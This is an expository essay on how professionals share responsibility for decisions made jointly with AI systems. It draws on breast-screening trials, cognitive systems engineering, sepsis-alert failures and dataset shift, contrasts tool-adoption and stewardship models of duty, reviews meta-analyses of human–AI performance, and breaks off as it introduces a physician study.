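# Professional responsibility for joint human–AI decision systems

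## Joint human–AI decisions and the duties of a professional

Professional responsibility consists of the duties that doctors, lawyers, auditors, engineers and other professionals owe to the people they serve and to the public. Most of these duties took shape when one identifiable person made each decision, perhaps with help from colleagues or juniors. Many professionals now make decisions together with artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which read scans, draft documents, rank risks and sometimes carry out whole tasks. A *joint human–AI decision system* is a professional, an AI system and the procedure that links them, treated as one unit that produces decisions.

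Breast cancer screening illustrates all of these parts. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the MASAI trial, researchers in southwest Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 either to that standard or to reading with an AI system called Transpara. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer ...*. The software gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fall on each score. One radiologist reads anything scored 1 to 9, and two read anything scored 10. From 8 upwards, the software also marks suspicious spots on the image. The readers can see the score from the start, but they keep the marks hidden until they have finished their own reading. They are instructed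 to recall women in the riskiest 1 percent for further tests unless the finding is an obvious false alarm. Difficult cases can go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide jointly.

One of the trial's examinations scored 10. The radiologists read it, switched on the marks, and saw a red circle around a small spiky mass. They recalled the woman, who had a 5-millimetre invasive cancer that had not reached her lymph nodes. The recall is hard to attribute to a single author, because the software circled the mass, the radiologists made the decision, and a rule set before the image was taken had assigned it to two readers instead of one. Had the examination scored 7, only one radiologist would have read it, without marks.

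Radiologists reading with AI detected 338 cancers among 53,043 women, against 262 among 52,872 under standard reading, and did 44 percent fewer readings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity ...*, followed the same women and found that screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it, and correctly cleared the same share of women without cancer. The trial compared one complete procedure with another, so nobody can tell from it how much of the gain came from the radiologists, the software or the reading rules.

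Changing the procedure changes the system, even if the software does much the same thing. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing the AI's results, and cases that the AI scores at 10 join those already going to a consensus meeting. The software can only add cases for discussion there, whereas in MASAI it determines how many people read each mammogram.

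### The pair as the unit of analysis

The idea of treating person and machine as one unit is about four decades old and came from industrial control rooms. Baxter (2011), in *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, traces it to problems of the 1970s, when computers were making plants more complex and badly deployed technology was leading to failures such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods named the approach and set out its programme in *Cognitive systems engineering* (1983, reprinted 1999). Its basic unit is the joint cognitive system. Sanderson (2017), in *Understanding Cognitive Work*, quotes the definition from their later work, in which a cognitive system, which may be a person or an intelligent device, is combined with other cognitive systems, or with objects or rules that it uses in its work. Rules count as "social artefacts", which is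 why the definition of a joint human–AI decision system includes the procedure.

Baxter notes that the boundary of such a system depends on its purpose and on what the analyst wants to know. To explain why one woman was recalled, the analyst need only look at the radiologists, the software and the reading rules. To explain why a screening programme kept missing some type of cancer for a year, the analyst would also need to include whoever set the score thresholds and whoever had the power to change them.

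Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, applied the idea to decision aids, using an imaginary but typical computer consultant. The user enters the data that the machine requests, the machine proposes a solution, and the user accepts or overrides it. Designers judged such machines by whether their solutions were usually right. Woods found that this design left the human to fetch data and filter out bad answers. The user remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has authority to override the machine. In practice, he argued, people who can only accept or reject a solution can fall into a "responsibility/authority double-bind". Some routinely reject the machine's output, while others never override it because the consequences for them of going against its advice and being wrong would be too severe. Woods added that very little was known about how well people can tell good machine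 answers from bad ones, or how they would keep that skill once the machine did most of the work.

He also drew on models in which a machine and a person decide in series, as when a guard responds to a smoke alarm. In these models, the pair can do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the machine raises an alarm and on the person's workload and monitoring habits. Even a very sensitive detector can be a poor aid, because its output quickly loses value as evidence for the person acting on it if it is biased towards one answer.

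Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist who had observed more than 100 airline flights from the cockpit, came to a similar view. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins (1995) asks how a crew keeps track of the speeds at which it must extend the wing flaps before landing. These speeds matter because an aircraft that flies too slowly for the shape of its wing can stall. In the MD-80 airliner, the pilots read the aircraft's weight from a display, find the card for that weight in a booklet, and post it where both can see it. They then set small markers around the rim of each airspeed dial to match the card, and each checks the other's dial. By the time the workload rises, they only need to watch the needle approach the markers. The speeds are in the card, the markers and the spoken checks as well as in the pilots' heads, and Hutchins concludes that "the memory of the cockpit is not made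 primarily of pilot memory". Testing only the pilots' recall would therefore miss most of what keeps the aircraft safe. Researchers call Hutchins's approach distributed cognition.

Evaluating a professional and an AI system as a pair changes what to measure and where to look for faults. A hospital that knows the separate error rates of its radiologists and its software still does not know their joint error rate. A good radiologist and a good algorithm can produce bad decisions if the procedure for combining their judgments is bad, for example because it leaves the radiologist no time to disagree.

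Hollnagel, Woods and Hutchins mostly explained how joint systems perform, which does not settle who should answer for the result. A regulator cannot discipline a whole system, such as a cockpit, as it would a professional. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) treats human and AI as cognitive partners of equal standing but reserves the final decision for the human. An analysis of performance cannot justify that reservation by itself. For professionals, much of the justification lies in the terms on which society lets them practise.

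### What makes a profession, and what its members owe

There is no agreed definition of a profession. Tapper and Millett, in *Revisiting the concept of a profession*, collected about twenty definitions, in which certain features recur: expert knowledge gained through long training, a licence or other restriction on entry, a duty to clients and the public that comes before income, and discipline by fellow members. In *Architects' status as professionals*, the ARBV, which regulates architects in the Australian state of Victoria, describes the licence as one side of an exchange in which the law keeps unqualified people out and members of the profession commit to upholding standards.

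The sociologist Eliot Freidson, whom Tapper and Millett quote, explains why these marks go together. Clients cannot judge the quality of the work, so they have to trust whoever does it. Their trust is reasonable only if practitioners put the client's interest and the public good above their own, and if the occupation makes sure that its members are competent. Some writers doubt that a "social contract" underlies this arrangement. *Re-opening Pandora's box* calls the contract historical guesswork at best, since doctors have largely inferred what the public expects of them. That criticism of the history seems fair, but Freidson's argument does not need a contract, because it rests on the client's inability to judge the work.

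AI complicates this argument. A patient who cannot judge a radiologist cannot judge the radiologist's software either, and the radiologist may not be able to judge it well, at least not from individual cases. Professionals can therefore be in a position similar to that of their clients, relying on something they cannot judge well.

The duties of a professional are familiar. *Competence* means knowing the field and keeping up with it; the criteria that Henry Benson put to the House of Lords, also in Tapper and Millett's collection, require education throughout a working life. *Care* means applying that knowledge to the case at hand. *Independent judgement* means reaching a view on the merits, whatever an employer or client wants or a machine recommends. *Same same but different*, following Freidson, treats this freedom of judgement as essential to professional work and as part of the case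 for letting professions regulate themselves. *Supervision* means overseeing work done by others, as when a law partner reviews an associate's brief or a senior auditor checks a trainee's tests. *Candour* means being honest with the client about what one did, how sure one is and what went wrong.

Supervision is probably the hardest of these to carry over to AI. A senior doctor supervising a junior once did the junior's job, so she recognises the usual mistakes. She can also ask the junior to explain a decision. An AI system may fail in ways no trainee would, and the explanation it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

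### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

People often use these words interchangeably, which does the most damage in joint decisions. Suppose that, in a programme run like MASAI, the software gives an examination a score of 3. One radiologist reads it and sees nothing, and the woman goes home. Eight months later another doctor diagnoses a cancer, and a second look at the original image shows that it was faintly visible.

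*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask, bear the consequences and correct any errors. The radiologist owes the woman an account of the reading. The head of the programme also owes her an account, because someone decided that an examination with a score of 3 would have only one reader. The head may also need to order a review of other low-scoring examinations.

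*Moral responsibility* concerns who deserves blame or praise, which depends on what people knew and what they could have done. A radiologist who looked carefully and missed a faint shadow may deserve no blame, but one who skimmed the image because the AI's score was low deserves some.

*Liability* is the legal duty to pay compensation or face a penalty for harm. If the radiologist was negligent, the hospital may have to pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. If nobody was negligent, the woman may get no compensation in many legal systems, but people still owe her an explanation.

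*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) defines authority as permission to commit an organisation to a decision, and distinguishes it from the obligation to account for that decision. The radiologist in the example had authority over the reading but not over the threshold. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) objects to this arrangement, in which clinicians are often accountable for the final decision even though many other factors shape it, and proposes better frameworks for joint accountability. Without some remedy, the professional risks becoming a *moral crumple zone*, taking the blame for a system over which he or she had little control. But if a whole group is accountable, the woman may find that each member refers her to another.

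### Advice, drafts and agents

How much a professional can fairly answer for depends partly on what the AI does. It may give *advice*, as Transpara's marks do. The professional still works from the original material and can form an opinion before looking at the AI's output. However, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making ...*, argue that medical "decision support" seldom helps doctors make a decision and usually gives them a finished conclusion that competes with their own judgement. They link this to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking.

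An AI system may instead produce a *draft for approval*, such as a note of a consultation, a contract clause or an audit memorandum. When the professional starts from a draft, errors on the page are fairly easy to catch, but omissions are harder, because finding them means going back to the source material, which the draft was largely meant to avoid. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes rules for such drafts. A qualified human must take responsibility for every documented conclusion and be able to defend it, and the AI must attach sources and a statement of uncertainty to every material claim. Humans retain sign-off on the ground that accountability cannot pass to a system that bears no professional liability. The paper also divides work between human and AI by stage within each task instead of by job title, which seems right given how much the stages of an audit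 differ.

Finally, the AI may *act as an agent under supervision*. It carries out a series of steps itself, such as matching payments to invoices and posting corrections, while the professional sets limits, monitors the work and intervenes. Many small decisions may take effect before any human reviews them, so the professional can no longer rely on checking each one beforehand.

Real systems mix these forms. In MASAI, the marks are advice, but the triage is closer to action, since the score determines whether one or two radiologists read the image and no human approves that choice case by case. A radiologist could handle the marks perfectly and still have no say in the triage that removed the second reader.

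### The question for professionals

In the American Medical Association's 2026 survey, 81 percent of physicians said they use AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023, and the average number of uses per physician rose from 1.1 to 2.3, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that nearly 1,700 physicians responded and that 39 percent use AI to summarise research and standards of care. The 81 percent figure covers any professional use, including paperwork, so it overstates how many doctors diagnose or treat patients jointly with an AI system. However, a research summary that omits a relevant trial can influence treatment just as an AI system's mark on a scan can.

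In the same survey, 85 percent of physicians wanted to be consulted or directly involved when their organisation decides whether to adopt AI. The association's guidance gives them part of that. Justice (2025), in *To implement health AI, first decide who's accountable*, quotes the association's chief medical information officer, Margaret Lozovatsky, who says clinical decisions "must still lie with clinicians". The guidance makes executives accountable for governing the technology, with advisory councils and front-line specialists contributing below them. Clinicians therefore still make the decisions about patients, but under rules over which executives have final authority.

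Whether that division is good enough depends on what professionals owe when they share a decision with an AI. Under the *tool adoption model*, they must choose an AI tool sensibly, use it competently and check its output in each case. The *stewardship model* adds a continuing duty to govern the joint system, which includes setting its scope, monitoring its performance, correcting it and withdrawing it if necessary. Under the first model, a radiologist in the MASAI trial has done her job once she has read the image carefully and looked at the AI's marks. Under the second, she and her colleagues must also ask whether images with a score of 7 should still be read by only one radiologist.

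## Adopting a tool and stewarding a system: two models of responsibility

Under the tool adoption model, a professional treats an AI system much as an accountant treats a spreadsheet. She is responsible for the case in front of her. If the system works poorly, she can stop using it, but nobody expects her to find out how it performs for her colleagues. The model's main attraction is that responsibility is clear, since whoever made a decision answers for it.

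### What adoption research measures

Research on why people take up tools at work dates largely from the 1980s, when organisations were buying computer systems that their staff often left unused. *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Davis, 1989) explained use by two beliefs. *Perceived usefulness* is how far a person believes a system would improve her performance at work, and *perceived ease of use* is how far she believes using it would be free from effort. In the technology acceptance model that grew out of this work, these beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, which leads to use. Ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in one of Davis's studies and with future use at 0.59 in another, and usefulness correlated more strongly in both. Davis suspected that ease matters mainly because people find a system more useful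 when it is easy to use.

In a companion study, *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989), Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw followed users for 14 weeks. By the end, intention correlated with use at 0.63 and accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in use. Perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in intentions, and what other people thought had no effect. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* later tested the revised model on an email system, recording what people did instead of what they reported.

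In 2003 Venkatesh and colleagues merged eight models of this kind into the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (UTAUT). In this theory, a person's intention to use a system depends on how much they expect it to improve their performance, how much effort they expect it to take, and whether people who matter to them think they should use it. The last of these, social influence, had made no difference in the 1989 study. Organisational support affects use directly. Age, gender, experience and freedom to choose alter the strength of these effects. Much the same factors matter for AI. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* discusses work by Xie and colleagues, who found that pharmacists' adoption of AI decision support depended on perceived usefulness, trust, and organisational and technical support.

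All of these models predict intention and use. They have no variable for whether decisions improve or whether anyone watches for failure afterwards. In these models, usefulness means what users believe about the software, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by a large American supplier of health record software, warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that when researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 percent of all hospitalisations. It scored 0.63 for telling septic patients from others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

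That product was a success by the standard of adoption. Davis and Venkatesh wanted to know why people use systems, and they learned a good deal about it. Their work is not at fault when a hospital mistakes a high rate of use for evidence that a system works.

### Why professionals accept or refuse AI

Professionals also weigh what will happen to them if the system is wrong, a concern that barely figures in the older models. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 people in the United States, held between October 2023 and October 2024. Six came from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Four considerations recurred: the person's experience and biases, their opinion of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others such as patients, clients and employers.

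Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff used AI to find and sort documents, but doctors seldom used the same kind of software to go through patients' histories. The difference depended partly on how easily people could catch mistakes. One public health worker pointed out that a wrong spreadsheet formula from an AI simply doesn't work. In medicine, both the benefit and the legal position were less clear. An interviewee from that field did not want an algorithm's instructions "unless they're going to take the liability away". A legal interviewee said that the defence can cross-examine a probation officer who predicts that a defendant will reoffend, but cannot challenge a computed risk score in that way.

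Yu and Talwalkar separate *adoption*, the voluntary and consistent use of a tool, from *reliance*, the rate at which people replace their first judgement with the AI's. The distinction is helpful because someone can adopt a tool and then rely on it far too much, but it concerns only individual users. The sample is small, everyone in it already had experience with AI, and AI has improved greatly since. The four considerations are therefore better read as a checklist than a ranking.

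Under the tool adoption model, a professional's first duty is to choose tools sensibly. But a clinician told the interviewers that doctors struggle to "judge what's a really good model", given how many people now build them. If so, an individual doctor can't do much to meet even this duty without help from people who have tested the product.

For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers who build AI into software at three large technology companies, 15 of them twice. The interviews were about large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Interviewees were comfortable with an LLM as a *tool*, which offers suggestions or drafts while a human decides. They hesitated when it became a *teammate* that contributed to the reasoning, because they could no longer tell who was responsible for a mistake. Some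 did like a teammate for brainstorming, as long as a person made the final judgement.

Teams sometimes rescued a doubtful project by narrowing the LLM's task or adding a review step. One engineer said the breakthrough was making the role clearer, not making the model better. When teams could not make the role clear, they often dropped the project, even if they expected it to perform well.

Calling an AI system a tool, then, is partly a way to keep accountability clear. It establishes who signs off on a decision, which is useful, but it doesn't make their approval well informed. Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that people who see an LLM as a tool attribute errors to the tool's limits or to misuse. That leaves out the case Woods described in 1985, in which a decent machine and a competent person perform badly together because of how someone has combined them.

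### Where the idea of stewardship comes from

A steward looks after something that belongs to other people. James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson built a management theory on this idea in 1997 as an alternative to agency theory, which assumes that managers will serve themselves at the owners' expense unless the owners monitor them and reward results. Stewardship theory holds that some managers identify with their organisation and find more satisfaction in serving it than in serving themselves. Tight control wastes such people and may sour them, so owners do better to give them discretion. The owner risks losing out by trusting a selfish manager, and the manager risks frustration by acting as a steward under close surveillance.

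Professions ask society for a similar kind of trust when they seek to regulate themselves. But the theory is mostly about motives, and a doctor can't learn from good motives how often an algorithm is wrong. Medicine has a more practical precedent for finding that out.

Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020) proposed in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* that health systems set up programmes to oversee these technologies, much as antibiotic stewardship committees oversee antibiotic use. The programmes would make sure the technologies are safe, effective and fair, and benefit diverse groups of patients.

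Antibiotic stewardship exists because a prescription can be reasonable for one patient while thousands of such prescriptions breed resistant bacteria. A doctor treating one patient can't see this happening, so a hospital needs someone to look at prescribing as a whole. The hospital in *Evaluating the effects of antimicrobial stewardship program on antimicrobial consumption* started its programme in January 2024, after resistance had risen markedly. A physician trained in infectious diseases and a clinical pharmacist lead the committee, with the pharmacist as co-lead. It also includes microbiologists, nurses, surgeons, heads of department and specialists in infection control, quality and information technology. Every quarter the committee reviews the hospital's use of each antibiotic and changes in resistance, and decides how to respond.

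Much of the work is daily and routine. At Intermountain Health, which ran 22 adult hospitals in Utah and Idaho at the time, front-line pharmacists got an alert whenever a blood culture was positive, and specialist pharmacists reviewed these cases from Monday to Friday. *Interventions to optimize duration of antibiotic therapy and encourage oral transition* describes a further step in 2019, when Intermountain required a specialist pharmacist or infectious disease physician to review every patient due to go home on intravenous antibiotics.

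*Stewardship prompts to improve antibiotic selection for pneumonia* reports the INSPIRE trial, which gives an idea of what such programmes can achieve. Some hospitals added education, feedback and on-screen prompts to their routine stewardship. The prompts recommended standard antibiotics for pneumonia patients at low risk of resistant infection. These hospitals cut days of broader-spectrum treatment by 28.4 percent compared with hospitals that had routine stewardship alone. Length of stay and time to intensive care did not differ significantly between the groups. Because both groups already had routine stewardship, the trial does not show how stewardship compares with having none.

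Two similarities support comparing AI with antibiotic stewardship. In both, the harm shows up across many cases but is hardly visible in any one, and someone other than the individual user has to keep count. The comparison is weaker in other respects. Antibiotic stewards mostly try to limit the use of drugs whose properties they know well. Stewards of an AI system may need to encourage its use on one ward and stop it on another, and the supplier may change the product with its next update.

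Hospitals and medical writers have nevertheless taken up algorithmic stewardship. At Duke Health, an expert group reviews, approves and manages predictive models intended for patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. For software that screens for diabetic eye disease, *Algor‐Ethics in Diabetes Care* suggests regular audits by a team of endocrinologists, ophthalmologists, data scientists and ethicists. *Algor-ethics*, written for intensive care, extends stewardship from a system's training to its ongoing evaluation and would adapt it to each hospital's data and infrastructure. A white paper from the surgical society SAGES, *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, compares bedside oversight with the work of clinical pharmacists who check how a hospital uses its drugs. It also recommends that a chief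 health AI officer vet new systems and phase out those that underperform. These sources propose or describe practices, so the case for stewardship still rests mainly on the analogy and on examples of what goes wrong without it.

Zhang (2026), in *Intellectual Stewardship*, applies the word far more widely, defining intellectual stewardship as "wisely governing intellectual activities", whether humans, AI or both carry them out. That means judging what work is worth doing, how to do it, with which tools and for what purpose. One of Zhang's models is the biblical Joseph, who stored a fifth of Egypt's harvest during seven good years to prepare for the famine that followed. For Zhang, good stewards develop what others have entrusted to them rather than just guarding it.

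Under Zhang's five principles, stewards should understand the state of knowledge in their field, divide thinking sensibly between people and machines, notice when circumstances change, exercise ethical judgement, and help themselves and their community to grow. Zhang writes about education and treats students as apprentice stewards. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests of these ideas. Its main use for professionals is that it treats governing AI as part of doing intellectual work well, whereas Eaneff and colleagues assigned it to a programme. Professionals would need both approaches, because a committee depends on members who notice problems, and an individual who notices one can rarely change a hospital's software.

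### The two models compared

In the table, "negligence" means a breach of professional duty. Courts may draw the line elsewhere.

| | Tool adoption model | Stewardship model |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the duty | The professional's own decision in each case | The joint system, including the procedure that links professional and AI |
| Time span | From choosing the tool to completing the case | From before first use until withdrawal |
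| Who holds it | The individual user; the deployer as buyer | Named professionals and the deployer, each with a defined part |
| Measure of success | A sound decision in this case; for managers, often the rate of use | How often human and AI together are right, across all cases and groups |
| Typical failure | Many careful users each cope with a fault that nobody adds up | A committee meets but lacks the power or time to change anything |
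| What counts as negligence | Accepting output unchecked, or using the tool outside its purpose | Also ignoring reports, not looking for a foreseeable decline, or leaving a known fault in place |

### A sepsis alert after the patients change

The Epic model gives each patient a risk score for sepsis and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. It had learned how fever relates to bacterial sepsis from earlier patients, but in spring 2020 Covid-19 began filling the wards with people whose fevers had another cause. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses this as an example of *dataset shift*, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to in practice. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts. Three to four weeks after the first Covid-19 admission, the hospital's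 AI governing committee switched the alerts off.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression by comparing the third week before the first Covid-19 case with the third week after it across four health systems. Patient numbers fell by 35 percent, but daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363, so staff were interrupted more often. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and they note that this rise could come from cancelled operations, which left a sicker group of patients in the hospitals. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee, call the alerts spurious.

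Michigan's problem was sudden enough for nurses to notice, but slower changes are harder to spot. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model built on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had on the earlier group, a change nobody on the ward would notice if it were spread over nine years.

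An invented example shows why. Suppose that, of every 1,000 patients in a hospital, 60 develop sepsis. The alert catches 36 of them and wrongly flags 113 of the other 940, which is close to how Epic's current version performed at one university hospital in Oregon. The hospital then merges with a rural one whose patients set off more false alarms. For every 1,000 patients, the alert still catches 36 cases but wrongly flags 235 people. The share of alerts that are correct falls from 24 percent to 13 percent.

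A ward doctor who sees ten alerts a month would expect two or three correct ones before the merger and one or two after it. But even before the merger, chance would give her one correct alert or none in about a quarter of months, so she can infer very little from a bad month. False alarms are also normal, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found six for every correct alert at the threshold its researchers chose. Someone who can see all 1,000 patients, however, will see the number of alerts jump from 149 to 271.

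Under the tool adoption model, the ward doctor examines the patient each time the alert fires and bases her decisions about tests and antibiotics on what she finds. She keeps looking for sepsis in patients without an alert. Her department makes sure staff know what the score means, and the hospital reviewed the evidence before buying the tool. After the merger, all of them can keep doing this without fault. The doctor correctly dismisses one false alarm after another and spends almost twice as much time on alerts as before. Eventually she, or a tired colleague, will probably dismiss a real one too quickly, and any inquiry will start with that decision.

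The stewardship model includes all of those duties and adds others. Finlayson and colleagues divide the added duties between frontline clinicians and a governance committee. The ward doctor reports patients who differ from those her service usually sees, and alerts that seem to overestimate or underestimate risk. The committee tracks the patient mix and the alert's accuracy, makes reporting easy, and tells people what it did with their reports.

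The department comes in between, and its part is probably the easiest to forget. It can review a few months of alerts, along with the sepsis cases that triggered none, and propose a different threshold or a pause. The hospital should have run the model on the rural patients before the merger, with the scores hidden from clinicians. It also has to give someone the authority to switch the alert off.

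An individual can do little of this work, as the choice of threshold shows. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's current version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. It was clearly better than the original, scoring between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same measure, compared with 0.63 in that earlier test. But the threshold needed to catch 60 percent of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, and at those thresholds staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts, and handling each alert carefully would not fix that.

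In the hypothetical hospital, switching off the alert would remove 36 correct warnings along with the 235 false ones. Whether that is worthwhile is a medical judgement about the whole hospital. It depends on how many of the 36 patients the staff would have caught anyway, and on how much the false alarms detract from everyone else's care.

### Where the contrast is too sharp

The Michigan case doesn't fit neatly into either model. The committee could act quickly because nurses had already noticed that the alerts were no longer much use. A nurse who silently clicked them away would not have been using the tool carefully, even by the tool adoption model's standards. Finlayson and colleagues want clinicians to compare a model's predictions with their own judgement and to ask often whether something about their practice has changed. Conscientious users do this anyway, and in doing so they already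 take a small part in governing the system.

Choosing a tool sensibly also leads to governing the system. According to the 2026 study of Epic's model, hospitals should test it on their own patients, but health systems commonly install such tools without doing so. The designers and developers whom Vishwarupe and colleagues describe were also governing a system when they narrowed an LLM's task so that they could keep calling it a tool.

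"Stewardship" also sometimes means no more than competent tool use. Zhang cites research in which productive knowledge workers practise "AI stewardship" by turning their intentions into queries, shaping the AI's responses and taking responsibility for the results. The main difference between the two models is whether someone has both the duty and the ability to act on a pattern across many cases.

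Ability here means, first of all, authority. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) adapts the meetings where doctors review deaths and complications to cover failures involving AI. It recommends a review body that is independent of AI developers and vendors, reports to the hospital's safety or quality committee, and can assign corrections and follow them up. The hospital should also define when a problem must go to its leadership, the vendor or a regulator. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives a smaller example, a project to predict how long patients would stay in hospital. The project's governance plan named clinical owners who could stop the AI if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns.

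Time matters about as much. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) treats governance as continuous work, because a system that does well today may get worse after an update or a change in how people use it. A single evaluation, however thorough, does not catch these later changes. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) summarises guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI. That guidance includes regular bias audits and training suited to each role, both of which require staff time.

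Hospitals faced the same problem earlier with antibiotic stewardship. The share of US hospitals reporting all seven core elements recommended by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rose from 41 percent in 2014 to 85 percent in 2018, largely because regulators and accreditors required or strongly urged hospitals to adopt them. *Bridging the Gap Between Strategy and Implementation in Antimicrobial Stewardship*, an expert consensus from northeastern Italy, proposes writing stewardship targets into the performance mandates of hospital chief executives and drawing up job descriptions for stewardship staff.

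An AI steward would need similar backing, whether or not professionals are the right people for the role. A ward doctor who becomes "AI lead" on top of a full clinic, without access to the alert data or the power to change the threshold, can do little more than forward complaints. If the alert then fails, colleagues and managers may ask why she did not prevent it, and she will be in the moral crumple zone for a whole system instead of a single case.

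## How accurately professionals and AI decide together

Whichever model applies, a professional has to check what the AI produces. Checking can remove errors and introduce new ones, and researchers have now run enough experiments to estimate both effects.

### Augmentation and synergy

*Augmentation* means that a human and an AI together do better than the human would alone. *Synergy* means that they do better than either would alone, which is much harder to achieve. A person who copies every answer from an excellent AI achieves augmentation but not synergy, because the person adds nothing to what the AI could do by itself.

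The relevant comparison depends on the alternative to a joint decision. Where the law requires a human decision, that alternative is an unaided professional, so augmentation is reason enough to use the AI. Where the AI could acceptably do the task alone, a pair without synergy performs worse than the AI and takes up the professional's time, so the professional's involvement needs another justification.

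Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, made both comparisons in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. AI agents carry out most of the analysis. They search for experiments in which people used generative AI, read the papers, extract the numbers, and repeat the process as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026, the meta-analysis included 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the usual spread of scores within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples.

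Humans and AI together outperformed humans alone by g = 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person does better than about 70 percent of unaided people. But the combination did worse than the better of human and AI alone (g = -0.35). On average, the experiments found augmentation but no synergy, and leaving each task to whichever of the two was better at it would have produced better results.

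The second figure rests on much less evidence, 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways too. Without eight outlying experiments, the figure shrinks to -0.20, which is still clearly negative. The first figure may be somewhat too high, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits. Both averages combine speed, accuracy and creative quality, and results varied so widely between experiments that neither average predicts how a particular hospital or law firm would fare. The AI agents may also have misread some papers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second agent, built on another company's model, found no wrong numbers in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

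*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier analysis by the same researchers, found the same pattern. It pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, humans and AI together performed better than humans alone (effect size 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (-0.23). Hardly any study appears in both analyses, so the shortfall is not specific to one generation of software.

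The earlier analysis also suggests a possible cause. When humans were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = -0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73 percent, for different tasks. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People who classified photographs of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

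In the 2026 data, people gained more from an AI that was stronger than they were. Dividing the task between human and AI was associated with more augmentation and more synergy. Explanations from the AI were associated with more augmentation. These comparisons are exploratory, and the experiments that divided the task may have differed in other ways, so the findings are best treated as hypotheses to test.

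Explanations may help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 2024 data and found positive synergy when people got both explanations and feedback on outcomes, but negative synergy when they got explanations alone. If this result holds up, it is a problem for the many professionals who learn late or never how a decision turned out.

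### A test with 46 physicians

An average over hundreds of tasks reveals little about how a professional and an AI lose accuracy when they decide together. Explaining that requires knowing who was right before they combined their answers, which Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant called CORA, which looks up passages in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then answers questions with links to the passages it used. It used Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic can run on its own computers.

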